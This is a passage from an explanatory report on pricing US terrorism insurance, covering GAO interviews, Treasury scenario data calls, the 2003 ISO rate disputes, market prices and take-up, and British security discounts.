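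This approach works best for conventional bombs, whose damage may extend only a few blocks. An insurer can cover many buildings in a city by choosing ones far enough apart that no truck bomb would damage more than a few. That spacing would not protect the insurer from a nuclear explosion, which could destroy or contaminate most of the city at once.

Insurers must also consider different kinds of policies together. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that a large NBCR attack on a densely populated area could cost workers' compensation insurers $483.7 billion and commercial property insurers $158.3 billion. Two large insurers told GAO that selling workers' compensation in high-risk areas made them less willing to cover NBCR damage to property. State law generally required them to cover the workers, so they could limit their exposure only by not covering the buildings.

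### What insurers told GAO

GAO's 2006 report on NBCR risks is one of the best sources on how far insurers trusted the models. GAO interviewed 12 insurers: seven private companies with large market shares, three specialty insurers, and the state workers' compensation funds of New York and California. Together, the private companies and state funds held 38% of the national market for workers' compensation and 16% of the market for commercial property and casualty insurance. GAO also interviewed three modeling firms, three reinsurers, three large brokers, three rating agencies, regulators and academics.

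Insurers and brokers generally had "little confidence" in the models' estimates of how often attacks would happen. The modeling firms' expert panels had no access to current classified information. Access might not have made the estimates reliable, since GAO had earlier found that some federal agencies with classified data also struggled to estimate the relative probability of different attacks.

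Insurers were more positive about the models' estimates of severity. They said the models could usefully simulate a particular attack at a particular place and estimate what it would cost them. Several insurers and brokers used models, including some they had built themselves, to manage their exposure. GAO did not test the models or report how many companies held each view, so its findings describe a common opinion among large firms but don't show how much of the industry shared it.

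Almost all the insurers said that nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) attacks were hard to insure because the size of the losses was uncertain. Property insurers said they would struggle to price NBCR cover even with the modeling firms' help.

Very little cover for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological (NBCR) attacks was available for commercial property. A Treasury survey found that 91% of insurers wrote some cover for conventional terrorism in 2003 and 2004, up from 73% in 2002. Only about 35% wrote any for NBCR attacks, and that figure includes any insurer that had sold even one policy for one type of weapon. Fewer than 3% of policyholders said they had bought NBCR cover, though many did not answer the question. One specialty insurer told GAO that it offered up to $10 million of biological and chemical cover for certain properties.

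Distrust of the models explains only part of the gap between 91% and 35%. TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. Standard policies had long excluded nuclear accidents and pollution, and insurers believed those exclusions would also apply to NBCR attacks, so they thought they could refuse to cover a dirty bomb even though they had to offer cover for a truck bomb. NBCR attacks could also cause far larger losses than conventional ones. Two of the three rating agencies considered NBCR risks generally uninsurable because of their size, and an insurer that took them on could have received a lower rating however good its model was.

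GAO studied the subject again in 2008, interviewing more than 100 people and organizations in the industry, in six places with different levels of terrorism risk. Property insurers still mostly excluded NBCR attacks. Developers in Washington, D.C., said insurers had quoted them premiums for NBCR cover that were five times the total cost of their property insurance. Some property owners had set up captive insurers (companies that cover their parent's risks) to obtain federal reimbursement under TRIA.

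The 2008 report also shows why modeled severity was less useful for NBCR attacks than for conventional bombs. RMS's estimates of property and workers' compensation losses in New York City ranged from $34 billion for a chemical attack to $584 billion for a nuclear bomb. For anthrax alone, its estimates for three scenarios were $118 billion, $254 billion and $501 billion. Another modeling firm found that an anthrax attack could cost 20 times as much in a crowded urban area as inside one large building. The cost would also depend on how thoroughly the authorities wanted contaminated areas cleaned, which they would probably decide only after the attack.

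Estimates of frequency differed widely too. One modeling firm estimated 0.6 terrorist attacks a year, while a large property insurer expected one every eight years. If both had used the same severity model, the insurer's expected loss would have been about a fifth of the modeling firm's. Some people in the industry told GAO that estimates of how often NBCR attacks would occur were too subjective to use in pricing.

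### The Treasury's yearly scenarios

The Treasury has collected data every year since 2016 from insurers in the federal terrorism program, and has required them to answer since 2017. In each year's request, known as a data call, it describes one imaginary attack and asks insurers what the attack would cost them. This severity exercise produces a scenario loss estimate for most of the industry, but doesn't estimate the probability of the attack.

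The US Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, sets out who had to respond by 15 May. The data call covers every insurer selling the kinds of commercial insurance in the program, except small insurers with less than $10 million of such premiums and captives that provided no terrorism cover. Only three groups have to estimate the loss from the scenario:

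- large domestic insurers, which have at least $1 billion of capital or of premiums in the program
- captives
- foreign insurers that no state has licensed but that may sell specialist cover there, known as alien surplus lines insurers

Small insurers, which earn 11% of the premiums, do not answer this question. The Treasury estimates that the large domestic insurers that replied in 2026 earned at least 99.7% of that group's premiums. For foreign insurers, the estimated response rate was between 85% and 95%.

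Insurers report their total loss and how much of it would be paid by policyholders through their deductibles, by the insurers themselves, by their reinsurers and by the federal government. The Treasury receives these figures only in combined or anonymous form.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday above Ashburn, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The explosion severely damages structures within 500 meters, including 11 data centers and an electrical substation. At the same moment, the group uses malware to disable a large cloud provider throughout the United States. A quarter of the provider's services are back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all of them after seven days. Most of the cyber losses are income that businesses lose while the cloud services they depend on are down.

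Policy terms again make a large difference to the insured loss. Cyber policies often cover lost income only after a waiting period. With a 24-hour waiting period, a business could claim nothing for an 18-hour outage, but six days of lost income for a seven-day outage.

The Federal Insurance Office published the results in June 2026:

| Type of insurer | Share of program premiums, 2025 | Property and workers' compensation loss | Cyber loss | All losses | Federal payment |
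|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic | 78% | $0.72 billion | $3.51 billion | $4.23 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Foreign surplus lines | 6% | $0.83 billion | $4.72 billion | $5.63 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Captive | 5% | $0.04 billion | $4.68 billion | $4.72 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Total | 89% | $1.59 billion | $12.90 billion | $14.58 billion | $4.85 billion |

(The physical and cyber losses that insurers reported add up to slightly less than the total they reported.)

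The cloud failure would cost insurers about eight times as much as the explosion. Insurers' shares of the loss would also differ greatly from their shares of premiums. Foreign surplus lines insurers earn 6% of the premiums but would bear 39% of the loss before federal payments, and captives earn 5% but would bear 32%. An insurer could not have estimated its share of the loss from its market share, because that depends on which of the affected businesses it covers.

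In the scenario the Treasury used in 2025, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost the same three groups $1.5 billion. Large domestic insurers would have received no federal money because their losses were smaller than their TRIA deductibles. In both scenarios, the surcharge on commercial policies would eventually repay the government in full.

The two parts of the Ashburn estimate require different information. For the explosion, the Treasury specifies the damage, so insurers mainly have to know what they cover within 500 meters and on what terms. For the cloud failure, they must work out which customers depend on the provider, which have backups, and how much income each would lose. Insurers have less experience with this second calculation, and the cloud failure accounts for most of the estimated loss.

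The cyber total may also be too high for a single event. The Treasury tells each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. Suppose one insurer would lose $100 million if provider X failed and $40 million if provider Y did, while another would lose $30 million and $90 million. Their answers would add up to $190 million, but the failure of either provider would cost them $130 million together. The error disappears if every insurer chooses the same provider.

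Nobody can check the estimates against a real attack of the same kind. Many insurers also use commercial terrorism models to make their estimates, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). If they use the same few models, a mistake in one could affect many estimates, and adding them up would not cancel it out.

Terrorism insurance programs in other countries also use scenarios. A 2026 report by an international forum of these programs and the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, includes a detailed estimate of the losses from a dirty bomb in France.

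### A $240 billion loss at a nuclear plant

The Federal Insurance Office produced the largest loss estimate in these Treasury reports, more than $240 billion for a nuclear-plant scenario, by running commercial terrorism models on the Indian Point plant, 36 miles north of Midtown Manhattan. The plant has closed, but the models treated it as still operating. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe Treasury's data calls and propose a similar exercise for frontier AI. They mention the nuclear-plant scenario in that description, but the estimate did not come from a data call.

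In one scenario, an airliner hits a reactor without releasing much radiation. The property loss is $3.9 billion, nearly all of it at the plant. In the other, attackers disable the safety systems and the wind carries radiation south over heavily populated areas. Damage to other people's property comes to $240.8 billion, and workers' compensation losses to $5.1 billion. The estimated loss therefore depends far more on how much radiation escapes and where the wind carries it than on damage to the plant.

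Most of the $240.8 billion would not be insured. Federal law limits the compensation available from nuclear operators and their insurers to about $16.1 billion, and standard commercial property policies exclude radioactive contamination. Even a reasonably accurate estimate of physical damage can therefore be 15 times what insurers would pay.

### From a scenario loss to a price

An insurer still needs an annual rate for the attack to turn a scenario loss into an expected loss. If the Ashburn attack had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, its expected cost to the three groups of insurers would be $146 million a year. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $14.6 million. The Treasury's exercise does not help an insurer choose between these figures, and a better damage estimate would not narrow the gap.

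An insurer that cannot estimate how often an attack will happen can still calculate how rare it must be for premiums to cover expected claims. Suppose the invented insurer with a modeled loss of $550 million collects $1.1 million a year for terrorism cover on the same buildings. Ignoring expenses and other possible attacks, the premiums cover its expected claims if such an attack happens less than once in 500 years on average. Its managers can then judge whether the attack is rarer than that, which is easier than estimating the rate unless they think it is close to 1 in 500 a year.

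Scenario losses are more directly useful for the part of the loading that pays for capital. If the insurer held $550 million to survive the attack, and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year, the capital would cost $27.5 million a year. The expected loss would be only $1.1 million a year if the attack had a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year. Federal payments and reinsurance would reduce the cost of capital. The insurer still has to judge probability when it decides which attacks it should be able to survive, for example if it prepares for a truck bomb but not for a nuclear one.

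An insurer can also use a scenario to justify some price differences. In the Treasury's example, a building within 100 meters of the explosion loses four times as much of its value as one 400 meters away. That ratio does not depend on how often attacks happen, so an insurer could use it to compare two buildings near the same landmark. To compare an office in Manhattan with an identical one in Omaha, the insurer would also need to estimate the chance of an attack on each city, which accounts for most of the difference.

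## From model to premium: the 2003 rate filings and the market since

In early 2003, regulators in New York and Washington objected to letting insurers charge for terrorism cover according to a catastrophe model's ranking of cities. The loss costs they eventually accepted came from negotiation as much as from modeling. Terrorism cover has since become cheap and widespread, but the models account for only part of its price.

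### Three tiers of cities

TRIA gave insurers less than three months after it became law, until 24 February 2003, to offer terrorism cover to all their commercial customers. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which supplied about 1,500 insurers with policy wording, data and loss costs, announced in November 2002 that it would price this cover using the new terrorism model from its subsidiary AIR (ISO, 2002). It would file a percentage surcharge for general liability and loss costs for property, to which insurers would add their expenses and profit.

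AIR's model had a database of individual landmarks, including "trophy" buildings that might attract attackers for their symbolic value. ISO reduced this detail to three tiers of cities. New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco were in the top tier, Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and Seattle in the second, and all other cities in the third. A building on the outskirts of a top-tier city had the same loss cost per dollar of value as one downtown.

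### Washington's objections

Larry Mirel, the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner, criticized the proposal in January, before ISO had filed any rates there. Brostoff's *Regulator Slams ISO Over Terror Projections* reports that he called its assumptions "off-the-wall." Mirel said ISO considered businesses in the District twice as likely to be attacked as those in Maryland and Virginia, and that insurance in the District could cost two to three times as much. ISO's spokesman, Dave Dasgupta, replied that the company had little historical data and was under great time pressure.

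PropertyCasualty360's *Terror Price Battles Begin; D.C. Regulator Questions Data* (2003) has the fullest account of Mirel's reasoning. He pointed out that the Pentagon, which was struck on September 11, is in Virginia, a state ISO had put in the lowest tier. He also asked ISO why an upscale department store in the District would pay much more than another across the street in Maryland, and he said ISO had trouble explaining why. The District also had no nuclear plants or biological laboratories, which people often named as prime targets.

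The Pentagon and the department stores are good evidence that a city boundary is a poor place to change the price. But they support mapping the risk more finely, whereas Mirel wanted ISO to spread the cost more widely, which would have made prices depend less on location. His point about nuclear plants is weaker, because RMS's experts ranked government buildings far above power plants as likely targets.

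The trade press was more sympathetic to ISO. PropertyCasualty360's editorial *Insurers Must Be Open, Clear When Pricing Terrorism Risks* accepted that Washington was an obvious target but asked whether ISO would pay Manhattan rates for its own headquarters in Jersey City, across the river from Ground Zero. It warned that insurers who could not justify their prices by location might be accused of redlining, which means denying customers coverage or overcharging them because of their location.

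### New York's refusal

New York's insurance superintendent, Gregory Serio, told a state Assembly committee that the proposal was "deeply troubling" and would put New York's rates 150% above those of other cities. He wanted rates based on past losses. "We don't allow modeling in New York," he said, as Hays reported in *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored*.

No insurer could have met that demand. The state's record contained one enormous terrorism loss, and Serio himself said that some proposals, for lack of data, might rely on a repeat of the World Trade Center attack. New York also had no equivalent of Florida's hurricane commission. Public debate was mostly about the prices the model produced and rarely addressed its attack rates.

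Alexander Grannis, who chaired the committee, complained that property owners in the Bronx had seen large increases although the borough had no trophy buildings. He suggested that insurers might be reacting to unfavorable verdicts from Bronx juries.

AIG, one of the largest sellers of terrorism insurance, rejected the method too. Its chief US underwriter, Richard Thomas, called AIR's analysis static because it did not allow for target substitution. He also objected that ISO would charge every commercial owner in New York's five boroughs the same rate, regardless of each building's risk. That objection applies more to ISO's tiers than to AIR's model, which distinguished landmarks from ordinary buildings.

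AIG used its own method to judge the risk. Thomas told the Los Angeles Times, in *Insurers Gauge Risks of Terrorism*, that the company looked for "symbols of America" and for targets where an attack could damage the economy, such as petrochemical plants on the Gulf Coast, and then estimated how severe an attack would be. This fits the preference for severity estimates that insurers later described to GAO.

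A spokeswoman for ACE, another large insurer, said it was comfortable using ISO's rates in some cases but would choose not to follow them in others. ISO's loss costs were a benchmark, so insurers did not have to charge them even after regulators approved them.

### The settlement

ISO reached agreement with New York and Washington on 13 February 2003, eleven days before the federal deadline. Serio announced that his department had rejected "150 percent rate increases," according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Dept., ISO Finalize Terrorism Loss Costs* (2003). The agreement capped increases at 25% for every class of property and every territory in the state.

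Serio had used the 150% figure first for the gap between New York and other cities and then for an increase in price. He also did not say what the 25% cap was a percentage of. If it was the loss cost for the rest of the property policy, the cap would have reduced a terrorism charge of 3 cents per $100 for any building whose existing loss cost was below 12 cents.

Hays (2003), in *ISO Agrees On Rates For N.Y.C And D.C*, lists the agreed figures for both places. OODA Loop, an intelligence consultancy, summarized a newspaper report that adds the figures for other cities. For a building insured for $100 million, they work out as follows:

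| Location | Loss cost per $100 of insured value | Loss cost per year, $100 million building |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan below 59th Street, commercial | 3 cents | $30,000 |
| Manhattan below 59th Street, residential | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Rest of New York City | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Downtown Washington, commercial | 3 cents | $30,000 |
| Rest of Washington | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Farther from Washington | 0.5 cents | $5,000 |
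| Houston, Philadelphia, Boston and Seattle | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Rest of New York State and about 95% of the country | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |

The last row corrects what is almost certainly a misprint. The published version of New York's announcement gives the loss cost for the rest of the state as ".001 cents" per $100, which would be $10 a year for a $100 million building. Hays repeats that figure but also gives it as $10 per $1 million of cover, and OODA Loop gives $1 per $100,000. Both equal a tenth of a cent per $100, so the published figure was probably in dollars, not cents. Commercial property in lower Manhattan therefore had a loss cost 30 times that of property upstate, rather than the 3,000 times implied by the misprint.

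The figures also suggest that the parties compromised by, in effect, moving the outer boroughs and most of Washington from the top tier to the second, with the same loss cost as Houston or Boston. The centers of both cities kept the highest rate. This answered Grannis's complaint about the Bronx, and some of AIG's, but a gap would have remained between Mirel's department stores. If the Maryland store was in the zone charged 0.5 cents, the District store's loss cost was 3.6 times as high.

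A loss cost of 3 cents per $100 equals the expected loss if terrorists completely destroyed the building once every 3,300 years on average. The upstate figure implies once every 100,000 years. Regulators changed both the map and the amounts during the negotiations, so these figures are no longer estimates from AIR's model, although the ranking of places stayed broadly the same.

ISO had not yet set rates for Chicago and San Francisco when it announced the agreements, and the outcome there is unclear. San Francisco newspapers had predicted premium increases of up to 150%, but Dasgupta called the predictions inaccurate, according to *SF Among High Risk Cities for Terrorism Insurance* (2003). Los Angeles's final tier is also unclear. The city was in the second tier before the settlement, but the later list has Philadelphia in its place. If ISO moved Los Angeles to the lowest tier, the loss cost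 for a $100 million building there was $1,000 instead of $18,000. RMS counted Los Angeles among the five urban areas with most of the country's expected loss.

New York continued to watch how insurers charged for terrorism cover. In October 2003, after a review that began with questions about charges to brownstone owners, New Hampshire Insurance Company agreed to give policyholders full information about their cover, according to Insurance Journal's *NYSID Reviews N.H. Terrorist Coverage* (2003).

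Models remained in use for property rates after the dispute. In 2007 another advisory organization, the American Association of Insurance Services (AAIS), began replacing its older rating factors with loss costs from a catastrophe model, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. In some states it divided the territory by zip code, more finely than ISO's original tiers. AAIS filed separate loss costs for attacks outside the federal program and for losses after the program expired. It extended the method to more policies that June, according to Insurance Journal's *Ill. Group Offers New Information on Terrorism Loss Costs, Rating Factors* (2007).

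### Workers' compensation rates

Because workers' compensation has to cover terrorism, a model's estimate could become a charge on nearly every employer in a state. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) used a model from EQECAT to prepare its filings in December 2002. It modeled 14 jurisdictions containing more than 75% of employees and proposed a single charge per $100 of payroll for each state. The charge covered only foreign terrorism because TRIA did not yet include domestic attacks. NCCI subtracted what it expected the federal government to pay.

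This method did not vary the terrorism charge by location within a state, so an employer in rural Illinois would pay the same charge per dollar of payroll as one in downtown Chicago. That avoided arguments over neighborhoods but left the model's estimates of how risk differed between locations unused.

NCCI published lower and upper estimates of terrorism loss costs for 11 states and the District of Columbia (Insurance Journal, *WCIRB Releases Summary of Terrorism Loss Cost Estimates for 11 States*, 2003). For California, EQECAT's preliminary estimates ranged from less than 1 cent to 4 cents per $100 of payroll, depending on the assumptions (Claims Journal, *Calif. WCIRB Anticipates Results of Terrorism Study*, 2003). An employer with a $50 million payroll would have owed less than $5,000 a year at the low end and $20,000 at the high end. Delaware approved 2 cents for employers in the ordinary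 market and 3 cents for those in the residual market, which covers employers that no insurer will take voluntarily (IRMI, *The Impact of TRIA on Workers Compensation Insurance*).

Insurers and rating organizations still use models for these rates. In 2018 California's rating bureau used RMS's model, with a catalogue of about 60,000 events, to study the state's exposure. The bureau (WCIRB 2018) reported a 9.5% annual chance of an attack large enough to trigger the federal program, which in 2019 required losses of more than $180 million. If that chance had stayed the same, the probability of no such attack from 2019 to 2026 would be about 45%, so the absence of one neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

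The Federal Insurance Office found in 2025 that, where insurers charged for terrorism, the charge made up 19.0% of workers' compensation premiums in the District of Columbia and 0.3% in Vermont. Part of this gap may come from differences in the price of ordinary injury cover. If the terrorism charge were 5 cents per $100 of payroll everywhere, it would be 20% of the premium for office staff whose ordinary cover costs 20 cents, but about 2.4% for factory workers whose ordinary cover costs $2. Washington has many office workers, so its high percentage exaggerates how much more its employers pay for terrorism cover per worker.

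### Prices and take-up since 2003

By August 2003 the market price for large buildings was well below ISO's loss costs. Gary Marchitello, a broker at Aon, told the Los Angeles Times that the owner of a $150 million skyscraper in a big city would probably pay $10,000 a year for terrorism cover, in addition to $105,000 for conventional insurance. Expected claims would be $27,000 a year at ISO's second-tier loss cost and $45,000 at the top rate. Marchitello's figure was a rounded example, and the policy might have covered less than the building's full value. Still, it suggests that insurers competing for a large customer did not treat the agreed loss costs as a minimum.

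Terrorism cover now makes up a smaller part of most premiums. When insurers charged for it within a policy that also covered other risks, the charge averaged 2.3% to 2.8% of the total premium from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.6% to 3.0% from 2019 to 2021, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Policies accounting for about 31% of premiums included terrorism cover at no extra charge. In 2025, the average share varied by state, from between 1% and 1.5% in the lowest states to 3% or more in the highest.

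Buyers of standalone policies, which cover only terrorism, paid an average of $554 per $1 million of cover in 2025, compared with $27 for terrorism cover within a broader policy. Owners usually buy standalone cover for properties that insurers consider likely targets, so the price difference mostly reflects a difference in risk between the two groups. Standalone policies accounted for 13% of terrorism premiums under the federal program but only about 1% of the property cover.

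Places of worship also pay more than average for terrorism cover, which made up 3.6% of their premiums in 2025, compared with 2.2% for policyholders overall. They were more likely to buy the cover, and the Federal Insurance Office suggested that this might explain the higher cost. Another possible explanation for both is that insurers and congregations consider places of worship more likely targets.

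The trend in take-up, the share of customers who accept the cover, depends on how one measures it. By number of policies, it rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% in 2006 and was 76% in 2025. Other measures have moved in different directions since 2018:

| Measure of take-up | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of premiums | 63% | 56% |
| Share of property cover | 75% | 41% |
| Share of liability cover | 68% | 77% |

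These figures leave out workers' compensation, where take-up is always 100%. Most policyholders still buy some terrorism cover, but a much smaller share of insured property value now has it. A federal advisory committee has suggested that some of the apparent decline may come from customers moving to other types of insurer.

Terrorism cover is about as common in large cities as elsewhere. In the 26 metropolitan areas that the Treasury tracks, 50% of property cover included terrorism in 2025, compared with 52% elsewhere. City owners may see more danger but also face higher prices, and take-up rates alone cannot separate these effects.

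### How much of the price comes from a model

RMS's *Quantifying US Terrorism Risk* attributes more than 75% of expected annual US terrorism losses to five urban areas: New York, Chicago, Washington, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The Treasury's 26 metropolitan areas contained 32% of the property exposure under the federal program in 2025. If those 26 include RMS's five, a dollar of property in the five carries at least six times the expected loss of a dollar elsewhere. Terrorism's share of the premium varies much less than that between states. But state averages hide differences within states, so insurers may be charging much more in a few city centers.

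Insurers often set the terrorism charge as a percentage of the whole premium, so it depends on unrelated risks. Suppose two identical warehouses are equally unlikely targets, but one costs $10,000 a year to insure and the other costs $60,000 because it is on a hurricane coast. A 2.5% terrorism charge is $250 for the first and $1,500 for the second, a difference that no terrorism model would produce.

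More than a third of terrorism premiums in 2025 came from liability insurance, which the models generally leave out. Domestic insurers, excluding captives, charged $1.28 billion for terrorism coverage under liability policies, out of a total of $3.59 billion. Terrorism premiums in the largest category of liability insurance rose from $445 million in 2024 to $1.14 billion in 2025. This jump probably reflects how insurers divide up premiums more than a new estimate of the threat.

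Even for property, a perfect estimate of the expected loss would not determine the price. RMS put the standard deviation of the yearly terrorism loss at nearly six times its mean, and insurers often set the loading as a fraction of the standard deviation. If an insurer's expected loss is $1 million, the standard deviation is nearly $6 million, and a fraction of 20% gives a loading of about $1.2 million. The premium before expenses is $2.2 million, more than half of it loading. For the car insurer with 100,000 drivers, whose standard deviation was 1.4% of its expected loss, the same rule gives a loading of only 0.3% of the expected loss.

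The loading falls if the insurer has plenty of other business. Suppose the results of its other policies have a standard deviation of $30 million and do not depend on terrorism. Adding the terrorism policies raises the total to √(30² + 6²), or $30.6 million. The loading is 20% of the $0.6 million increase, or $120,000. A large, diversified insurer could therefore charge $1.12 million for cover that would cost $2.2 million from a company selling only terrorism insurance. This may be one reason terrorism cover is cheaper as part of a broader policy. The advantage shrinks if an attack would also bring large claims on the insurer's other policies, as September 11 did.

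### Federal reinsurance, capital and competition

Because the free federal reinsurance pays only for large losses, it reduces an insurer's loading even more than it reduces the expected loss. For example, the insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums would pay only $300 million of a $700 million loss, but all of a $100 million loss. Suppose the chance of an attack each year is 1 in 500 for the larger loss and 1 in 50 for the smaller one.

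| | Without federal payments | With federal payments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $3.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Standard deviation | $34.4 million | $19.5 million |
| Premium, with a loading of 20% of the standard deviation | $10.3 million | $6.5 million |

In this example the expected loss falls by 24% and the premium by 37%. Marchitello's skyscraper price fell by about half after Congress created the program, though reinsurers had also had more time to rebuild their capital.

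In 2025, large domestic insurers charged an average of $41,629 for standalone policies without federal support and $18,025 for those with it. The Federal Insurance Office could not tell how much of the difference came from the lack of support. Policies that provide more cover would cost more anyway, and the office does not collect data on the amount of cover under unsupported policies.

Federal support cannot by itself explain the long fall in prices. Aon told the Treasury that property terrorism prices had fallen by about 80% since the program began, and credited the program. But over the same period Congress made insurers keep more of the risk, which should have raised prices.

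More capital is one likely cause. Federal reports put terrorism reinsurance capacity at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005, and insurers reported $74.6 billion in 2022, although the two figures come from different methods. The capital behind reinsurance of all kinds grew by nearly 85% between 2014 and 2025. Little of this growth came from investors buying terrorism catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster occurs. The Federal Insurance Office knew of only two terrorism programs that had issued them, one British and one French, with about £100 million and €100 million of protection.

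When reinsurance is plentiful, insurers can compete harder for customers, and cheap terrorism cover is an easy concession on a much larger policy. The free cover on nearly a third of premiums could result from this competition. Insurers may also be treating rare events as impossible, which is how Kunreuther and Pauly explain the free cover before 2001. But a model could also justify free cover, because at ISO's lowest loss cost a shop insured for $1 million would owe $10 a year, which is hardly worth collecting.

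The lack of large claims has also helped keep prices low. An insurer that charged too little in 2005 has not yet lost money as a result, and one that charged more may have lost customers. Clark warned hurricane insurers about the same pattern in 1986.

From 2003 to 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, an average of $2.8 billion a year. Captives earned another $13.1 billion. A loss the size of September 11 (about $59 billion in 2024 dollars) once every 50 years would cost an average of $1.2 billion a year, less than half of what the non-captive insurers earned in premiums. If such a loss occurred once every 20 years, the average would be $3 billion a year, slightly more than those premiums. These comparisons ignore federal payments, expenses and all other attacks.

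## Whether terrorism premiums rewarded security

Insurers' comments to GAO suggest that in the United States, the owners of two similar office towers on the same street would usually have paid about the same for terrorism cover, even if only one tower had guards, barriers and a screened mailroom. In Britain, a large business with good security could get up to 10% off its premium.

Catastrophe models gave US insurers little help in distinguishing buildings with good security from those without it. LaTourrette and Willis found that the security setting in RMS's model went largely unused because insurers lacked information on individual buildings. The model did account for construction, using details such as height, age and building materials that RMS took from several sources, including a company that maps major cities. A newer steel building could therefore have a lower modeled loss than an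 old masonry one, but hiring guards did not lower a building's modeled loss. Guards are also less permanent than a building's frame, since an owner can dismiss them soon after the policy starts.

### What US insurers looked at

GAO interviewed six insurers for *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017), four of them among the ten largest. One charged the same rate everywhere, and four charged more in densely populated areas. Insurers also considered a customer's industry, how many people occupied the building, and how close it was to airports, federal buildings and subways. One insurer sorted customers into low, medium and high risk by industry, then set a price within a range based on location and occupancy. None of these factors measures how well an owner has protected a building.

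One insurer said it considered security when deciding whether to accept a client, looking for round-the-clock guards, perimeter fencing and intrusion detectors. Because TRIA obliges insurers to offer terrorism cover, an insurer that thought a building was too poorly protected would have to refuse the whole policy. Good security could therefore give an owner more insurers to choose from, and competition among them might lower the price even if none offered an explicit discount for security.

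Three insurers doubted that protection was worth its cost, because terrorists might change tactics in response. GAO had asked them about a possible federal charge for terrorism insurance, so they were not explaining their own prices. Their objection also depends on how tactics would change. If terrorists attacked another building instead, the protected building's insurer would get the full benefit and could afford a discount. If they attacked the same building another way, such as by parking a bomb in the street instead of the garage, the insurer would benefit much less.

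Six insurers cannot represent the whole market, and some owners may have negotiated discounts privately. But terrorism cover is so cheap that no discount could have paid for much security. At the 2025 average of $27 per $1 million, terrorism cover within a broader policy costs $2,700 a year for a $100 million building. A 10% discount would save the owner $270 a year, while one guard on duty around the clock at $20 an hour costs about $175,000.

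Owners may also have received a small, unintended reward for ordinary security. Guards and fences deter thieves and arsonists, so an insurer might cut the ordinary premium from $100,000 to $95,000. If it sets the terrorism charge at 2.5% of that premium, the charge falls from $2,500 to $2,375, even if the guards would do nothing to stop a terrorist.

### Britain's discount

Pool Re, the British reinsurance pool, had more influence over prices than any single US insurer. It charged insurers a tariff that varied by zone. Zone A was central London, including the City, the West End and Canary Wharf, and Zone B covered other major cities and urban areas (Insurance Journal, 2020). Insurers could charge their customers whatever they liked, but they tended to pass on the tariff plus a small loading, according to Willis Towers Watson's broker's note *Pool Re broadens its reach* (2018). A discount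 from Pool Re was therefore likely to reach the building's owner.

Before 2018, Pool Re gave a 2.5% discount to businesses in a security program run by the National Counter Terrorism Security Office. In 2018 it doubled the discount to 5% and added a second way to qualify, an online questionnaire called the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool, which Insurance Journal (2018) reported had police accreditation. The questionnaire covers five categories of security and compares a business's answers with official British advice (Pool Re, 2022). The discount rose to 7.5% in 2020 and had reached 10% by 2022. A business that qualifies keeps the discount for three years, according to Pool Re.

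Small businesses could not get this discount. youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool* says the tool was open only to policyholders with at least £50 million of insured property, most of it not domestic. City Security Magazine's *POOL Re* adds that typically only larger organizations with sophisticated measures could qualify. Many of them probably had those measures already, in which case the discount rewarded existing security without creating any more. If a business paid £20,000 a year for terrorism cover, for example, a 10% discount would save it £6,000 over three years.

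It is hard to say whether 10% was the right discount. A building can suffer from a bomb aimed at its neighbor or a chemical release across the city, and its own guards can prevent neither. If a third of its expected loss comes from attacks that guards could stop, and good security prevents 30% of those, the expected loss falls by 10%, which would justify the discount. If all of the expected loss comes from such attacks, and security prevents 60% of them, the fair discount is 60%. A single percentage for every qualifying business cannot reflect these differences, although it saves an owner more money where the tariff is higher.

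In April 2025, Pool Re replaced the zone tariff with a single premium for each insurer's whole portfolio, which it calculates using its own terrorism model (Pool Re, 2024). The table of discounts in its guide to the new scheme covers only policies that limit the insurer's payment to less than the full insured value, so the future of the security discount is unclear. Insurers still have to reinsure all their eligible terrorism cover with Pool Re, which stops them from keeping the safest buildings and passing on the rest.

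The new scheme could give insurers more reason to ask about security. Each insurer pays its own losses up to a yearly limit, called its retention, and can choose a higher retention in return for a lower premium. Pool Re (2025) said the change would give insurers more freedom to underwrite according to their own appetite for risk. An insurer that knows which customers are well protected could accept a higher retention with more confidence. But the premium it pays Pool Re will reflect its customers' security only if Pool Re's model includes security and the insurer has the information to report. RMS's security setting failed because insurers lacked that information.

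### When protection affects other owners

Even an insurer with perfect information might set a discount that is wrong for the country as a whole. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argued that accurate premiums would encourage owners to buy too much protection, because protecting one property moves part of the risk to its neighbors when terrorists switch targets.

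In their model, the chance of a successful attack on a target is ρ(*s*, *r*), where *s* is what the owner spends on protection and *r* is what the attackers spend on attacking it. The attackers have a fixed budget and divide it so that an extra dollar adds equally to their chance of success at every target. If one owner adds protection, an extra dollar achieves less there, and the attackers move money elsewhere. The change in that owner's risk for each extra dollar of protection is

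∂ρ/∂*s* + (∂ρ/∂*r*) × (d*r*/d*s*).

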